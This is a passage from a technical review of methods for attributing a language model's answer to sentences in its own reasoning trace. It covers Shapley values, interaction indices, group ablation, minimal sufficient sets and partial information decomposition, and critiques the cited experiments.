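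| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

CoSP-0 is the best predictor on average, though its correlation in individual settings ranges from −0.63 to 0.82. Two thirds of the settings have only 13 or 14 sets of examples, and with so few, a correlation below about 0.53 could easily be due to chance. By the efficiency axiom, the sum of the Shapley values equals v(N) − v(∅), so computing it takes two runs per problem and no Shapley calculation.

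Xin and colleagues also altered either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring expression by deleting it, replacing it with dots, or introducing an error into its result or its whole calculation. Accuracy was nearly always higher when they altered the lowest-scoring expression, so the scores carry some information about importance. They did not compare their ranking with a leave-one-out ranking, which would have shown whether the extra computation was worthwhile.

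The benefit of averaging over coalitions might be small in this setting. Xin and colleagues assume that expressions seldom duplicate each other, which is plausible for short solutions but not for a long trace that states the same number six times, where averaging can help most.

### Finding interactions without testing every subset

SPEX and ProxySPEX are designed for longer inputs. As the previous section explained, Kang and colleagues use the Fourier transform of v in SPEX and assume that only a few of its terms are large. This assumption can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. For example, if the output contained just one Fourier term, hiding any one member of a certain group would flip its sign, and hiding anything else would have no effect. One run with everything visible and one with each part hidden in turn would identify the group, whatever its size, in n + 1 runs instead of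 2ⁿ.

Real outputs contain many terms. Kang and colleagues choose the masks so that the results give sums of different groups of terms. If a sum contains only one large term, the method can identify it as above and subtract it from the other sums. This may leave another sum with only one large term, and the process repeats. Engineers use similar techniques to correct errors in transmitted messages.

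SPEX can handle more than 1,000 input parts. For the 128-sentence input described earlier, its settings imply about 27,000 runs, compared with about 276 million possible groups of up to five sentences. SPEX fixes its masks in advance, so early results do not affect which sentences it hides later. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many runs, which would be roughly 2,700 for an input of that length. It fits boosted decision trees to the outputs for random masks, then extracts the interactions from the trees. A tree can represent an interaction by splitting first on whether one sentence is present, then on whether another is.

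Both methods handle jointly needed facts better than many copies of one fact. Six perfect copies produce 63 non-constant Fourier terms, each only 1/64 in size, so the effect is not sparse and is hard to separate from noise. A single decision tree would need six splits to isolate the masks in which every copy is missing. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the interactions are not sparse.

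Their main tests are on sentiment classification and two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. Nobody appears to have published an application of either method to a model's own reasoning trace. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) calls SPEX highly transferable because it treats the model as a black box, but notes that it has been tested on only a few datasets. The paper also questions the comparison with HotpotQA's human annotations, which list the relevant facts without stating how they combine. Agreement with these annotations suggests that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it correctly identified whether they are jointly needed or interchangeable.

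On a trace, either method could reuse each run to score every later sentence, as Gao and Wei and colleagues do.

### Objections to scoring coalitions

#### Most coalitions are unnatural texts

The Shapley value gives as much weight to contexts with two sentences as to contexts with fifty. A model rarely processes a trace with most of its sentences missing, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Gao raises this concern about the underscores.

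Restricting the test to nearly complete traces would avoid the problem but bring back the zero scores. Blocking attention instead of deleting text can make sparse contexts less strange, though models are not trained for that either.

Another response is to exclude coalitions that make no sense. *Interaction indices for games on combinatorial structures with forbidden coalitions* (2011) extends interaction indices to games with these exclusions. A researcher might allow sentence 33, which restates the result of sentence 32, only in coalitions that include sentence 32. But sentence 33 could then never supply the number alone, so the restriction itself would give sentence 32 all the credit and sentence 33 none.

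#### Symmetry ignores the order of the trace

A commenter on Gao's post objected that the Shapley value lets a coalition form in any order, while order matters in language. The sentences never change places in the text, which partly answers the objection. But the Shapley value does ignore that the model wrote one copy first and may have written the other because of it.

Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orderings that respect a known causal or temporal order. If only the trace's own order is permitted, three sources get the following values.

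| Rule | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| majority | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| parity | 1 | −1 | 1 |

This takes only n + 1 runs and gives each rule a different pattern. But some sentences again get zero credit, and each of the first three patterns could also mean that only one sentence matters. Under AND, the last sentence gets all the credit only because the others came earlier. One compromise is to fix the order only where one sentence clearly derives from another and average over the remaining possible orders, so that independent derivations still share the credit.

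The appropriate version depends on the question. There is reason to favour the earlier copy when asking where the information entered the trace, but not when asking what the model can draw on when it writes the target.

#### The result depends on how researchers simulate absence

Gao replaced digits with underscores, Tsai and colleagues deleted words, and Dhamdhere and colleagues set a word's vector to zero. As with single removals, a sentence's score can depend on the removal method.

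The method of filling in absent features can affect which axioms hold. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) compares a marginal approach, which draws replacements without regard to the features that are present, with a conditional approach, which draws replacements that fit them. With the marginal approach, the Shapley–Taylor index gives zero to any feature that the function ignores, but with the conditional approach it may give such a feature a nonzero value.

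Suppose the model reads a fact from sentence a and always ignores sentence b, which repeats it. If a researcher replaces a with an unrelated sentence, the target loses its support whether or not b is present, so a gets a Shapley value of 1 and b gets 0. If another language model instead writes a replacement for a that fits the remaining text, it can recover the fact from b. Sentence b then restores the target through the replacement, and each sentence gets 1/2. This second, conditional score shows what information the text contains, while the first, marginal score shows more directly what the model uses. To map the model's dependencies, a researcher should therefore avoid filling gaps from the surrounding text.

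#### Cost

An exact Shapley calculation for sentence 60 of the base-16 trace would take 2⁶⁰ runs, or about 10¹⁸. Sampling random orders of the 60 earlier sentences makes an estimate feasible. With 100 orders, it would take about 6,000 runs, and the estimate for each of six perfect copies would be 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.04. Leave-one-out would take 61 runs, but it would give each copy a score of zero because the other five remain when one is removed.

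An interaction index in regression form can take fewer evaluations to estimate. For film reviews of 15 words, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 evaluations to estimate the pair terms of Faith-Shap to a set accuracy. Sampling random orders took about 2,800 for Shapley–Taylor and 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index. With 17 features in a table of bank customers, the three indices took about 890, 7,400 and 10,400 evaluations, respectively.

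Researchers can also select a few important units first and calculate interactions only among those. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this for their text models, choosing the words with a gradient-based method. For a trace, the choice of filter matters because selecting sentences by their leave-one-out scores would discard the copies before their interactions could be calculated.

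## Group ablation and minimal sufficient sets

Shapley values and interaction indices average over many combinations of sentences. Group ablation, which removes several sentences at once, can identify which specific combinations are sufficient for the target and which are necessary for it.

### Sufficient sets and breaking sets

As in the NESS test, v(S) is 1 if the sentences in S are enough for the target and 0 otherwise. A minimal sufficient set is enough for the target by itself, but no longer enough if any sentence is dropped. Removing a minimal breaking set from the full trace destroys the target, but removing only part of the set does not.

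Suppose sentences 1 and 2 together give the answer, sentences 3 and 4 together also give it, and no other combination does. The minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. A researcher has to remove at least one sentence from each pair to destroy the answer, so the minimal breaking sets are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}.

A target survives any removal that leaves one of its sufficient sets intact, so every breaking set must contain at least one member of every sufficient set, or "hit" it. Every sufficient set likewise hits every breaking set, so a complete list of one kind determines the other.

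| Target | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal breaking sets |
|---|---|---|
| needs any one of three copies | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| needs all three sentences | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| follows from either of two derivations | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} |
| needs sentence 58 and any one of five copies (sentence 59 of the base-16 trace) | 58 paired with 32, 33, 35, 39 or 40 | {58}, {32, 33, 35, 39, 40} |

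A sentence has a positive leave-one-out score only if it is a breaking set by itself, which means it belongs to every sufficient set. In the example with two derivations, none of the four sentences does, so they all score zero.

Removing sentences in pairs finds the breaking sets in that example, but the results are easy to misread. Each pair whose removal destroys the answer has one sentence from each derivation. Removing sentences 1 and 2, which form one derivation, leaves the answer intact because 3 and 4 remain. A graph that linked sentences whenever their joint removal mattered would connect sentence 1 to 3 and 4, in the other derivation, but not to 2, in its own.

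### Sentences that do harm

The link between the two kinds of set assumes that v is monotone, meaning that adding a sentence never takes support away:

v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S is a subset of T.

A wrong or distracting sentence can violate this. Suppose that sentences 1 and 2 give the right answer, sentence 5 makes a false claim that misleads the model, and sentence 6 corrects it. The model answers correctly from the full trace and also from {1, 2}. If a researcher removes only sentence 6, the false claim stands and the model answers incorrectly. So {6} is a breaking set, although it shares no sentence with the sufficient set {1, 2}. Something similar could happen in the base-16 trace, where sentences 8 and 11 state the wrong 20-bit result and later sentences correct it.

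False claims and their corrections can also make a search that removes one sentence at a time stop too early. If sentence 6 confuses the model when sentence 5 is missing, neither can be removed alone, and the search ends with four sentences when two would be enough. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* acknowledges that a smaller sufficient set may be reachable only by changing several steps at once. If v is monotone, a sufficient set from which no single sentence can be removed contains no smaller sufficient set.

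### Choosing which groups to remove

A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 11 billion sets of six. Researchers can test all the pairs, and perhaps all the triples, but they have to choose which larger sets to test.

How often a random group destroys the target depends on how the redundancy is structured. Three separate derivations of five sentences each have 5³ = 125 minimal breaking sets, so about one triple in 3,900 destroys the target. Three copies of a single sentence, the hardest case for an uninformed search, have only one such set, so a researcher would have to find one particular triple among 487,344.

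#### Position in the trace

A simple way to ablate a group of steps is to remove a continuous block. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) uses blocks of set lengths, such as 10% or 20% of the trace. *Verbosity-Aware Rationale Reduction* (2024) reports that removing one to four sentences from the start of a written solution barely changed the probability that Mistral 7B assigned to the answer. Removing sentences at random or from the end lowered that probability more, and the drop grew with the number removed.

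Blocks are a poor way to find copies, which are often scattered. In the base-16 trace, five of the six statements of 419,430 before sentence 60 are in sentences 32 to 40, but removing that block would still leave the number in sentence 58. A block's content also depends on its position. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, a panel of language models classified 30% of late steps as conclusions but only 2% of middle steps. Removing a late block might therefore have a large effect mainly because it removes the stated answer.

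#### Similarity of meaning

Researchers can also group sentences that express the same content and remove each group as a whole. They could find the groups by comparing sentence vectors or by asking a language model to identify pairs of sentences that repeat each other, as *CoTJudger* does. Its prompt allows each step to be marked as repeating at most one earlier step, so linking the pairs gives separate groups.

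Clustering mistakes can affect the results in opposite ways. If a cluster misses one copy, ablating it leaves the target intact, and the cluster looks irrelevant. If it includes a different fact that the target also needs, ablating it removes the target whether or not the other members are copies.

If removing the whole cluster loses the target, a researcher can distinguish these cases by putting back one member at a time. If each member restores the target on its own, the members are interchangeable. If none does, the target needs more than one of them. For a cluster of m sentences, this takes m + 2 runs, including one with the full trace and one without the cluster.

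#### Graphs that label repetition

In *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a graph of reasoning steps in which Claude Haiku 4.5 labels each link as support (the later step requires the earlier one), context (the earlier step helps but is not required) or restatement. The restatement links could identify groups of steps to remove together, but Zhou and colleagues use them to give repetition less credit during reinforcement learning.

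They give the final answer a credit of 1 and pass it backwards. Each step divides its credit among the steps it depends on, in proportion to the weights of the links:

credit(i) = Σ (w_ij / W_j) · credit(j),

where j runs over the later steps linked to i, w_ij is the weight of the link, and W_j is the total weight of all links into j. Support links have the largest weight, context links have less, and restatement links have none.

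Suppose step a derives a result, step b restates it, and the answer uses it. If the annotator links the answer only to a, a gets all the credit. If the annotator links the answer to both, each gets half. If the annotator links the answer only to b, b gets all the credit and passes none back, because its only incoming link is a restatement. Step a and the derivation behind it then get nothing. The method therefore works best if annotators link later steps to the original statement.

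Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this method and measured an average accuracy of 81.9% on four mathematics benchmarks. When they shuffled the credits among the steps of each trace during training, accuracy was 79.1%. This suggests that the labels are useful for training, but it does not show that a model's answer depends on the steps in the way the graph describes. The labels also depend on the annotator. When three language models labeled the untrained model's traces, the shares of steps with no links were 7.6%, 10.6% and 15.3%.

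#### Random subsets

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a step-level test that removes or keeps random subsets of a response's steps and averages the results. Basu and Chakraborty call this part preliminary. Their score has the same form as SLRC, but each subset contains a fifth of the steps, rounded down.

For a response of five to nine sentences, a fifth rounded down is one sentence, so the test is the same as removing or keeping single sentences. This may be why the scores of an unnamed "Model A" (0.86 on GSM8K and 0.87 on SST-2) match those the same researchers report for o4-mini in their single-sentence tests. If Model A is o4-mini, the earlier doubts about unreadable replies apply here too.

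The choice of unit can also reverse the conclusion. On 50 GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B's necessity score was 0.13 for tokens and 0.80 for steps, while Qwen3-0.6B's was 0.48 for tokens and 0.08 for steps.

In a longer trace, removing random subsets tests groups of sentences, but the subsets seldom contain every copy of a fact. Removing 28 of 144 sentences at random removes both copies of a fact stated twice about 3.7% of the time, and all six copies of a fact stated six times about once in 30,000 attempts. Keeping only 28 sentences removes all six copies 27% of the time, but also removes most of the other information the target might depend on.

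### Greedy deletion

Greedy deletion chooses each removal based on the steps already removed. It starts with the full trace, deletes a step if the target survives without it, and continues until no remaining step can be deleted. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* uses a version that tests every remaining step in each round and deletes the one whose removal does the least harm. For 144 steps, this takes at most 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 checks, compared with about 2 × 10⁴³ for testing every subset.

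The paper divides traces into steps larger than sentences, typically about ten per trace. Greedy deletion removed 46% of the steps on average and kept the original answer in 86% of cases. The 86% is surprising because greedy deletion removes a step only when the answer stays the same, so it should keep the answer every time. One possible explanation is that the model's replies vary randomly, which would let some deletions pass by luck and fail when the model answers again.

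When the target depends on a repeated fact, greedy deletion keeps one copy, but the result does not show that there were other copies or that a different derivation would have been enough.

The sufficient set that the procedure finds depends on the order in which it deletes sentences. With the two derivations {1, 2} and {3, 4}, deleting sentence 1 first makes 3 and 4 necessary, so the procedure ends with {3, 4}. Deleting sentence 3 first leads to {1, 2}. A researcher can find further sets by excluding a member of each set already found and running the procedure again. If the first run gives {3, 4}, excluding 3 gives {1, 2}. Excluding both 3 and 1 leaves no sufficient set, so {1, 3} is a breaking set. Repeating this eventually finds every set, but a long trace may have too many to list.

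### Important steps in mathematical reasoning

The study by Nikankin and colleagues is the most detailed of those considered here on group removal in reasoning traces. They studied five models on MATH-500 and HARP, a set of competition problems, and split the traces roughly into sentences. They looked for a core, the shortest subsequence of steps that meets two conditions.

The first condition is sufficiency. They give the model the problem and the selected steps, add a phrase such as "So the answer is", and sample five completions. Sufficiency is the share of completions that are correct, and it must be at least 0.8, or four out of five.

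The second condition, attainability, excludes text that the model would have been unlikely to write. The sentence "The answer is 19" is sufficient alone, but a model would rarely begin its solution to a hard problem that way. Nikankin and colleagues compare the perplexity of the selected steps with that of the full trace and that of the correct answer given immediately:

attainability = 1 − (PPL(selected) − PPL(full)) / (PPL(immediate answer) − PPL(full)).

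For example, if the perplexity is 1.4 for the full trace, 9.4 for an immediate answer and 3.0 for the selected steps, attainability is 1 − 1.6/8.0 = 0.8, which is just enough to pass.

#### Filters and the sufficient prefix

Before searching for cores, Nikankin and colleagues excluded problems that the model answered incorrectly or could solve without reasoning. They also removed shortcut steps, which either state the answer or are sufficient by themselves. Each shortcut step is a sufficient set with one member, so every breaking set of the original trace must include all the shortcut steps.

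They kept a problem only if its trace was still sufficient without the shortcut steps. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on HARP, only 1,022 of the 3,014 problems that had passed the other filters (34%) passed this one. For GPT-OSS-20B, 68% passed. The results therefore leave out many traces from which the model could not answer immediately without the shortcut steps.

They then cut each trace to its sufficient prefix, the shortest opening part that meets both conditions. On average, the prefix contained 34% to 64% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset. Cutting the trace removes later checks and alternative derivations, so the search covers one path to the answer. This makes the cores easier to interpret, but they show how much of the first successful path the model needs, not how many paths the trace contains.

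#### Three rankings

Testing every subset of the prefix was not feasible, so Nikankin and colleagues used greedy deletion with three different rankings.

The activation-based ranking starts from a matrix of pairwise scores, each measuring how strongly a small change to the earlier step's input vectors would affect the probabilities of the later step's tokens. They trace influence back from the last step of the prefix and keep the steps that account for a chosen share of it, raising the share until the selection meets both conditions. They then try to delete the remaining steps, starting with those with the least average influence on later steps.

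For the token-based ranking, a language model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the text, identifies the steps that do not contribute to the answer, and then ranks the rest by importance. The third ranking is random, and every step of the prefix except the last is a candidate for deletion. With the activation-based ranking, the procedure also retries failed deletions after successful ones, since removing one step can make another removable.

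The table shows the average size of the core as a percentage of the prefix.

| Model | HARP: activations | HARP: random | HARP: judge | MATH-500: activations | MATH-500: random | MATH-500: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
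| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

The activation-based ranking gave cores containing 18.0% to 30.8% of the prefix, compared with 21.8% to 33.4% for random order and 31.4% to 42.5% for the judge. Nikankin and colleagues write that the activation-based ranking consistently gives the smallest cores, but random order gave smaller ones for OLMo-3 on HARP. On average, cores from the activation-based ranking were only about 2.5 percentage points smaller than those from random order.

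### How many cores does a trace have?

If a trace had only one minimal sufficient set and v were monotone, every order of deletion would end with that set. The judge's cores were 5 to 12 percentage points larger than the random ones, which suggests that many prefixes have more than one core and that the cores differ in size. Part of the difference could come from the first stage. If the steps the judge selected were not sufficient, later deletions would rarely pass the test, and the resulting set would stay large.

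Trying deletions in random order can work well. Suppose the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. The procedure can delete whichever sentence it tries first, because the other derivation remains, and that deletion determines which derivation survives. In random order, the first sentence belongs to the longer derivation three times out of five, so the procedure usually ends with the shorter one, and the average size is 2.4 sentences. If a judge ranked the longer derivation as more important because it is more explicit, the procedure would try those sentences last and always end with three, while a ranking that favoured the shorter derivation would always leave two.

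If most cores of a trace are about the same size, even a perfect ranking could not produce a much smaller core. The small gap between random and activation-based rankings therefore does not mean that the activation-based scores carry little information about importance.

Sampling noise may also have narrowed the gap. A deletion that lowers the true rate of correct answers to 60% still passes the four-out-of-five test 34% of the time. Random order tests more candidates, so it has more chances to delete a useful step by luck. Sampling new completions for the final cores would show how many are really sufficient.

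The cores probably overlap at least partly across deletion orders. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to predict which steps random deletion had kept, and the probes were right 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the kept steps had depended only on the order of deletion, the probes could not have done better than chance. Most likely, some steps belong to most cores and others to none. Repeating random deletion on the same trace and counting how often each step survives would test this directly.

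Many steps may fall between these extremes. Nikankin and colleagues label a step removable only if the first stage excludes it, and important only if it stays in the core, which leaves 40% to 53% of the prefix unlabelled. The unlabelled steps had enough influence to pass the first stage but were dispensable in the second. They probably include many of the copies and alternatives that a study of redundancy most needs to examine.

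### Large removals and unfamiliar text

Removing many steps can change an answer simply because the remaining text is unlike what the model normally reads. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each chosen group with random groups of the same size. The raw removal score and this comparison disagreed in 53 of 120 cases across ten models and six reasoning tasks. In 49 of those 53, the chosen group appeared important only by the raw score. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a commonsense dataset, the raw score was 0.95, but the chosen group beat random groups only 19% of the time.

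Results also depend on how the text is removed. In tests on individual words, Basu and Chakraborty either deleted the unselected words or replaced them with words from other examples. For Llama-3.2, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the selected words beat random ones 86% of the time with deletion but only 43% with replacement.

Models can sometimes cope with very unusual text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that removing all natural language from reasoning traces lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and that accuracy was still 83% when the remaining lines were also in arbitrary order. It also found that the numbers and the explicit answer were indispensable, so the result may mainly show that models can find an answer in disordered text, rather than reason from it.

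Nikankin and colleagues' attainability condition limits how strange the remaining text can be. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.99 made the cores larger. They attribute this to non-essential steps that remain only because they make the text more typical of the model.

The condition can also keep steps for a reason unrelated to the answer. If a researcher deletes the calculation that leads to 419,430, the number appears without explanation, which raises the perplexity. The procedure might then keep the calculation even though the model needs only its result. Some steps in a core may therefore be there only to make the others plausible, so a core is not quite a minimal sufficient set.

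### Joint removal compared with single removal

Nikankin and colleagues found that changing a single step rarely mattered, which they attribute to redundancy. The result was the same when they paraphrased a step or replaced its activations with an average from unrelated contexts.

They do not specify whether the shortcut steps were still in the chain. If they were, the model could have read the answer from one of them, and we could infer little from the result about redundancy among the earlier steps.

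The results on cores support the redundancy explanation. Deleting any single step from a core makes the remaining steps fail at least one of the two conditions. If the condition that fails is sufficiency, and deleting the same step from the full chain has no effect, the step is redundant in the sense defined earlier. But the cores contain only about 7% to 19% of the full chain, so the few single deletions that did matter could have been concentrated in core steps. Reporting the single-step results separately for those steps would show whether this was the case.

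Yuan and colleagues' experiment with documents gives a clearer comparison. Covering all the known copies of a fact made models lose far more correct answers than covering only one.

A similar test for reasoning traces would take little computation. Bogdan and colleagues suppress attention to one sentence at a time, but the same method can block several sentences in a single forward pass. A researcher could run the joint test suggested earlier for sentence 59 of the base-16 trace, blocking the five earlier statements of 419,430 separately and then together. Comparing the joint score with only the single scores would not be enough, because blocking more text tends to increase the divergence whatever the text contains.

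The researcher should therefore also block random groups of five earlier sentences at similar distances from the target. If none of 50 random groups changes the prediction as much as the five copies do, the formula from Basu and Chakraborty's significance test gives p = 1/51, or about 0.02. The experiment would take 57 forward passes: one with nothing blocked, five with single sentences blocked, one with all five blocked, and 50 with random groups blocked.

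## Information decomposition: unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Group ablation detects copies only if a researcher finds them all and removes them together. A researcher can instead use information theory to measure how much of one sentence's information about the answer is also in another sentence. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two sources provide about a target into three kinds: redundant, which either source provides; unique, which only one source provides; and synergistic, which requires both.

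### Mutual and conditional information

The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about A. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes. Mutual information is the average reduction in this uncertainty from learning X:

I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A | X).

Conditional mutual information is what X adds for someone who already knows Y:

I(A; X | Y) = I(A; X, Y) − I(A; Y).

This has the same form as a leave-one-out score. The decomposition splits the terms as follows:

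I(A; X) = redundant + unique to X

I(A; Y) = redundant + unique to Y

I(A; X, Y) = redundant + unique to X + unique to Y + synergistic.

Subtracting the second line from the third gives

I(A; X | Y) = unique to X + synergistic.

The redundant part cancels, so conditional information excludes whatever X shares with Y. If X and Y are exact copies, conditional information is zero, which is why RISE, the score by Sengupta and colleagues, assigns zero to both.

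The table shows three cases in bits. In the first, X and Y both equal A, which is a fair coin toss. In the others, X and Y are independent coin tosses that determine A.

| Case | X alone | X and Y | X given Y | Redundant | Unique to X | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two copies of A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A = X XOR Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A = X AND Y | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

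Under XOR, A is 1 if exactly one of X and Y is 1. Knowing only one source leaves A equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two together determine it. The variables here are the values that sentences state, whereas the earlier tables of rules concerned which sentences were present.

The redundant part minus the synergistic part equals I(A; X) + I(A; Y) − I(A; X, Y), so a researcher can calculate this difference without any further definition. But the difference can be zero when both parts are present, as in Williams and Beer's example with half a bit of each. They also show that the standard extension to three sources gives 1 bit both for three copies of a bit and for the parity of three independent bits, so it cannot distinguish pure redundancy from pure synergy.

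### Defining the redundant part

The decomposition has three equations and four unknown parts, so one part needs its own definition. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) gives the limits on the redundant part if no part may be negative. The redundant part is then at least I(A; X) + I(A; Y) − I(A; X, Y), and at most the smaller of I(A; X) and I(A; Y). For two copies both limits are 1, so all definitions that meet this condition agree. They also agree on 0 for XOR, but for AND they can give anything from 0 to 0.311.

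The values in the table follow Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*. They start from the idea that X has unique information only if there is some decision that a person could make better by knowing X than by knowing Y. This depends on how each source relates to A, and not on how the sources relate to each other. They define

unique to X = min I_Q(A; X | Y),

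where Q runs over all joint distributions that preserve the relationship between A and X and the relationship between A and Y. In the AND case, X and Y relate to A in the same way, so one permitted Q makes Y always equal to X. Under that Q, X adds nothing to Y, so its unique information is zero. The equations then give the other parts.

### How SLIDER scores a step

In *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Zhang and Dutta apply this definition to reasoning traces with a method called SLIDER. Mutual information requires a distribution, but a single trace provides only one value for each step and one for the answer. So they use GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the problem and its trace up to 50 times, changing the numbers but keeping the order and logic of the steps. They discard any version with a different number of steps than the original.

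The steps are roughly paragraphs. If a trace has more than ten, another language model divides it again into at most ten, so that the current step is not too short compared with everything before it. For each step, SLIDER then does the following:

1. A small text encoder turns the current step, all the preceding steps joined together, and the answer into three vectors.
2. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts each kind of vector into ten groups across the rewritten versions.
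3. SLIDER counts how often each combination of groups occurs and calculates the four parts of the information about the answer.

The Step-wise Repetitive Reasoning Index, or Step-RRI, compares the parts:

Step-RRI = redundant − η · max(unique to the current step, synergistic),

where η is a constant of at least 1. A positive value marks the step as repetitive. With η = 1, a copy in the first row of the table scores 1 and a source in the XOR row scores −1.

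Halder and colleagues prove that Step-RRI is positive for a step that only repeats. They assume that the step consists of material about the answer that is already in the past, plus filler that is independent of both the past and the answer. Given the past, such a step provides no further information about the answer, so its conditional information is zero. Conditional information is the sum of the unique and synergistic parts, and neither can be negative, so both are zero. The step still has information about the answer, all of which must be redundant.

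The converse does not hold. Suppose the answer is yes or no with equal probability, and the past and the current step each indicate the right answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. The redundant part is then 0.53 bits, the synergistic part is 0.21 bits, and neither source has unique information. With η = 1.25, Step-RRI is 0.27, so the step counts as repetitive although it raises the total information from 0.53 to 0.74 bits. Halder and colleagues intend repetition to include alternative routes to the same conclusion, which makes sense for shortening traces, but it means the index can't distinguish a duplicate from an independent derivation.

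### What the estimates measure

One of the paper's examples is a GSM8K problem that asks how many hours James runs each week if he runs x miles a day, five days a week, at 10 miles an hour. QwQ-32B reaches the answer in step 4, checks it by another method in step 5 and confirms it in step 6. With η = 1.25, Step-RRI is positive at steps 5 and 6, which matches how a reader would probably judge those steps.

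However, the answer is always x/2, and step 1 already states x. Exact mutual information does not depend on how much computation it takes to get from x to x/2. Given step 1, no later step adds information about the answer, so even step 4, which does the final calculation, should be purely redundant. SLIDER reports mostly unique information for step 4 because the encoder and the ten clusters lose some of what the text contains. This loss may be useful because it separates text that states the answer from text that only determines it. But the result depends on what a small encoder preserves, which may differ from what the reasoning model can extract from the text.

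The number of clusters also matters. Halder and colleagues tried 10, 15 and 20 for this problem and concluded that the overall pattern was stable. With the parts they report and η = 1.25, Step-RRI for step 5 is 0.15, 0.13 and −0.01 respectively, so the step no longer counts as repetitive with 20 clusters.

The paper uses 1,000 versions for this example but at most 50 per problem in its larger experiments. Dividing the past, the current step and the answer into ten groups each gives 1,000 possible combinations, far too many to estimate from 50 versions. Even two unrelated variables, each spread evenly over ten groups, would appear to share about 1.2 bits on average in a sample of 50. The paper describes no correction for this bias.

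### Experimental results

Halder and colleagues tested Step-RRI on *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that grade individual reasoning steps. Its redundancy category has about 750 problems, with annotations marking steps that add length without affecting correctness. Step-RRI classified steps with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for the cosine similarity between a step and what came before it, and 48.4% for a measure of how much each step reduced QwQ-32B's uncertainty about the next token. The researchers set the threshold for each method on separate data.

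The gains of 10.3 and 13.5 percentage points are over weak baselines, neither of which clearly beats chance. The paper does not give the share of steps that are redundant, so it is unclear how well a rule that always answered "not redundant" would do. A language model that reads the trace and marks repetitions, as in *CoTJudger*, would be a stronger baseline.

The second experiment used Trajectory-RRI, the number of steps in a trace with a positive Step-RRI. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, its rank correlation with trace length was 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Halder and colleagues computed these correlations from group means, after sorting the traces by length into 50 groups of about 20. Averaging over 20 traces removes most of the variation between them, so a correlation of 0.3 across individual traces could become about 0.8 across the means. On AIME 2025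 the correlations were 0.75 to 0.89, but they came from only seven groups, drawn from at most 30 problems.

Trajectory-RRI is also a count, so it would tend to rise with length even if every step had the same chance of a positive score. The share of steps with a positive score would be a better test of whether longer traces are more repetitive.

In the third experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on traces for 1,000 GSM8K problems. Each problem had one trace from QwQ-32B and one from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and they chose the one with the higher Trajectory-RRI with a set probability. Varying this probability gave nine training sets, with average Trajectory-RRIs from 1.71 to 3.50. Models trained on sets with higher averages wrote longer answers (a rank correlation of 0.98) and got lower efficiency ratings from a language model (−0.97). Accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 89.5%.

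This shows that the index can select training data that leads to shorter reasoning with little loss of accuracy. But traces with a higher Trajectory-RRI tend to be longer, so choosing the shorter trace, without measuring information, might work just as well. The paper does not report that comparison.

### Association and causal dependence

The main advantage of the decomposition for a dependency graph is that a copy can get a positive redundancy value, whereas leave-one-out gives it zero. In the base-16 trace, SLIDER could mark a step that restates 419,430 as repetitive. But SLIDER compares the step with everything before it, so it would not identify which earlier sentence the step repeats. It also could not mark the first statement of the number as redundant, because the copies come later.

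The scores describe associations across rewritten traces, which need not be causal. Suppose a trace for the running problem included the aside "Twice that distance would be 2x miles". Both the number in the aside and the answer change with x, so the aside has information about the answer even if the model ignored it. SLIDER also never runs the reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on the altered problems. GPT-4o-mini writes the new versions, so the score cannot show how QwQ-32B would have responded to a change in one of its own steps.

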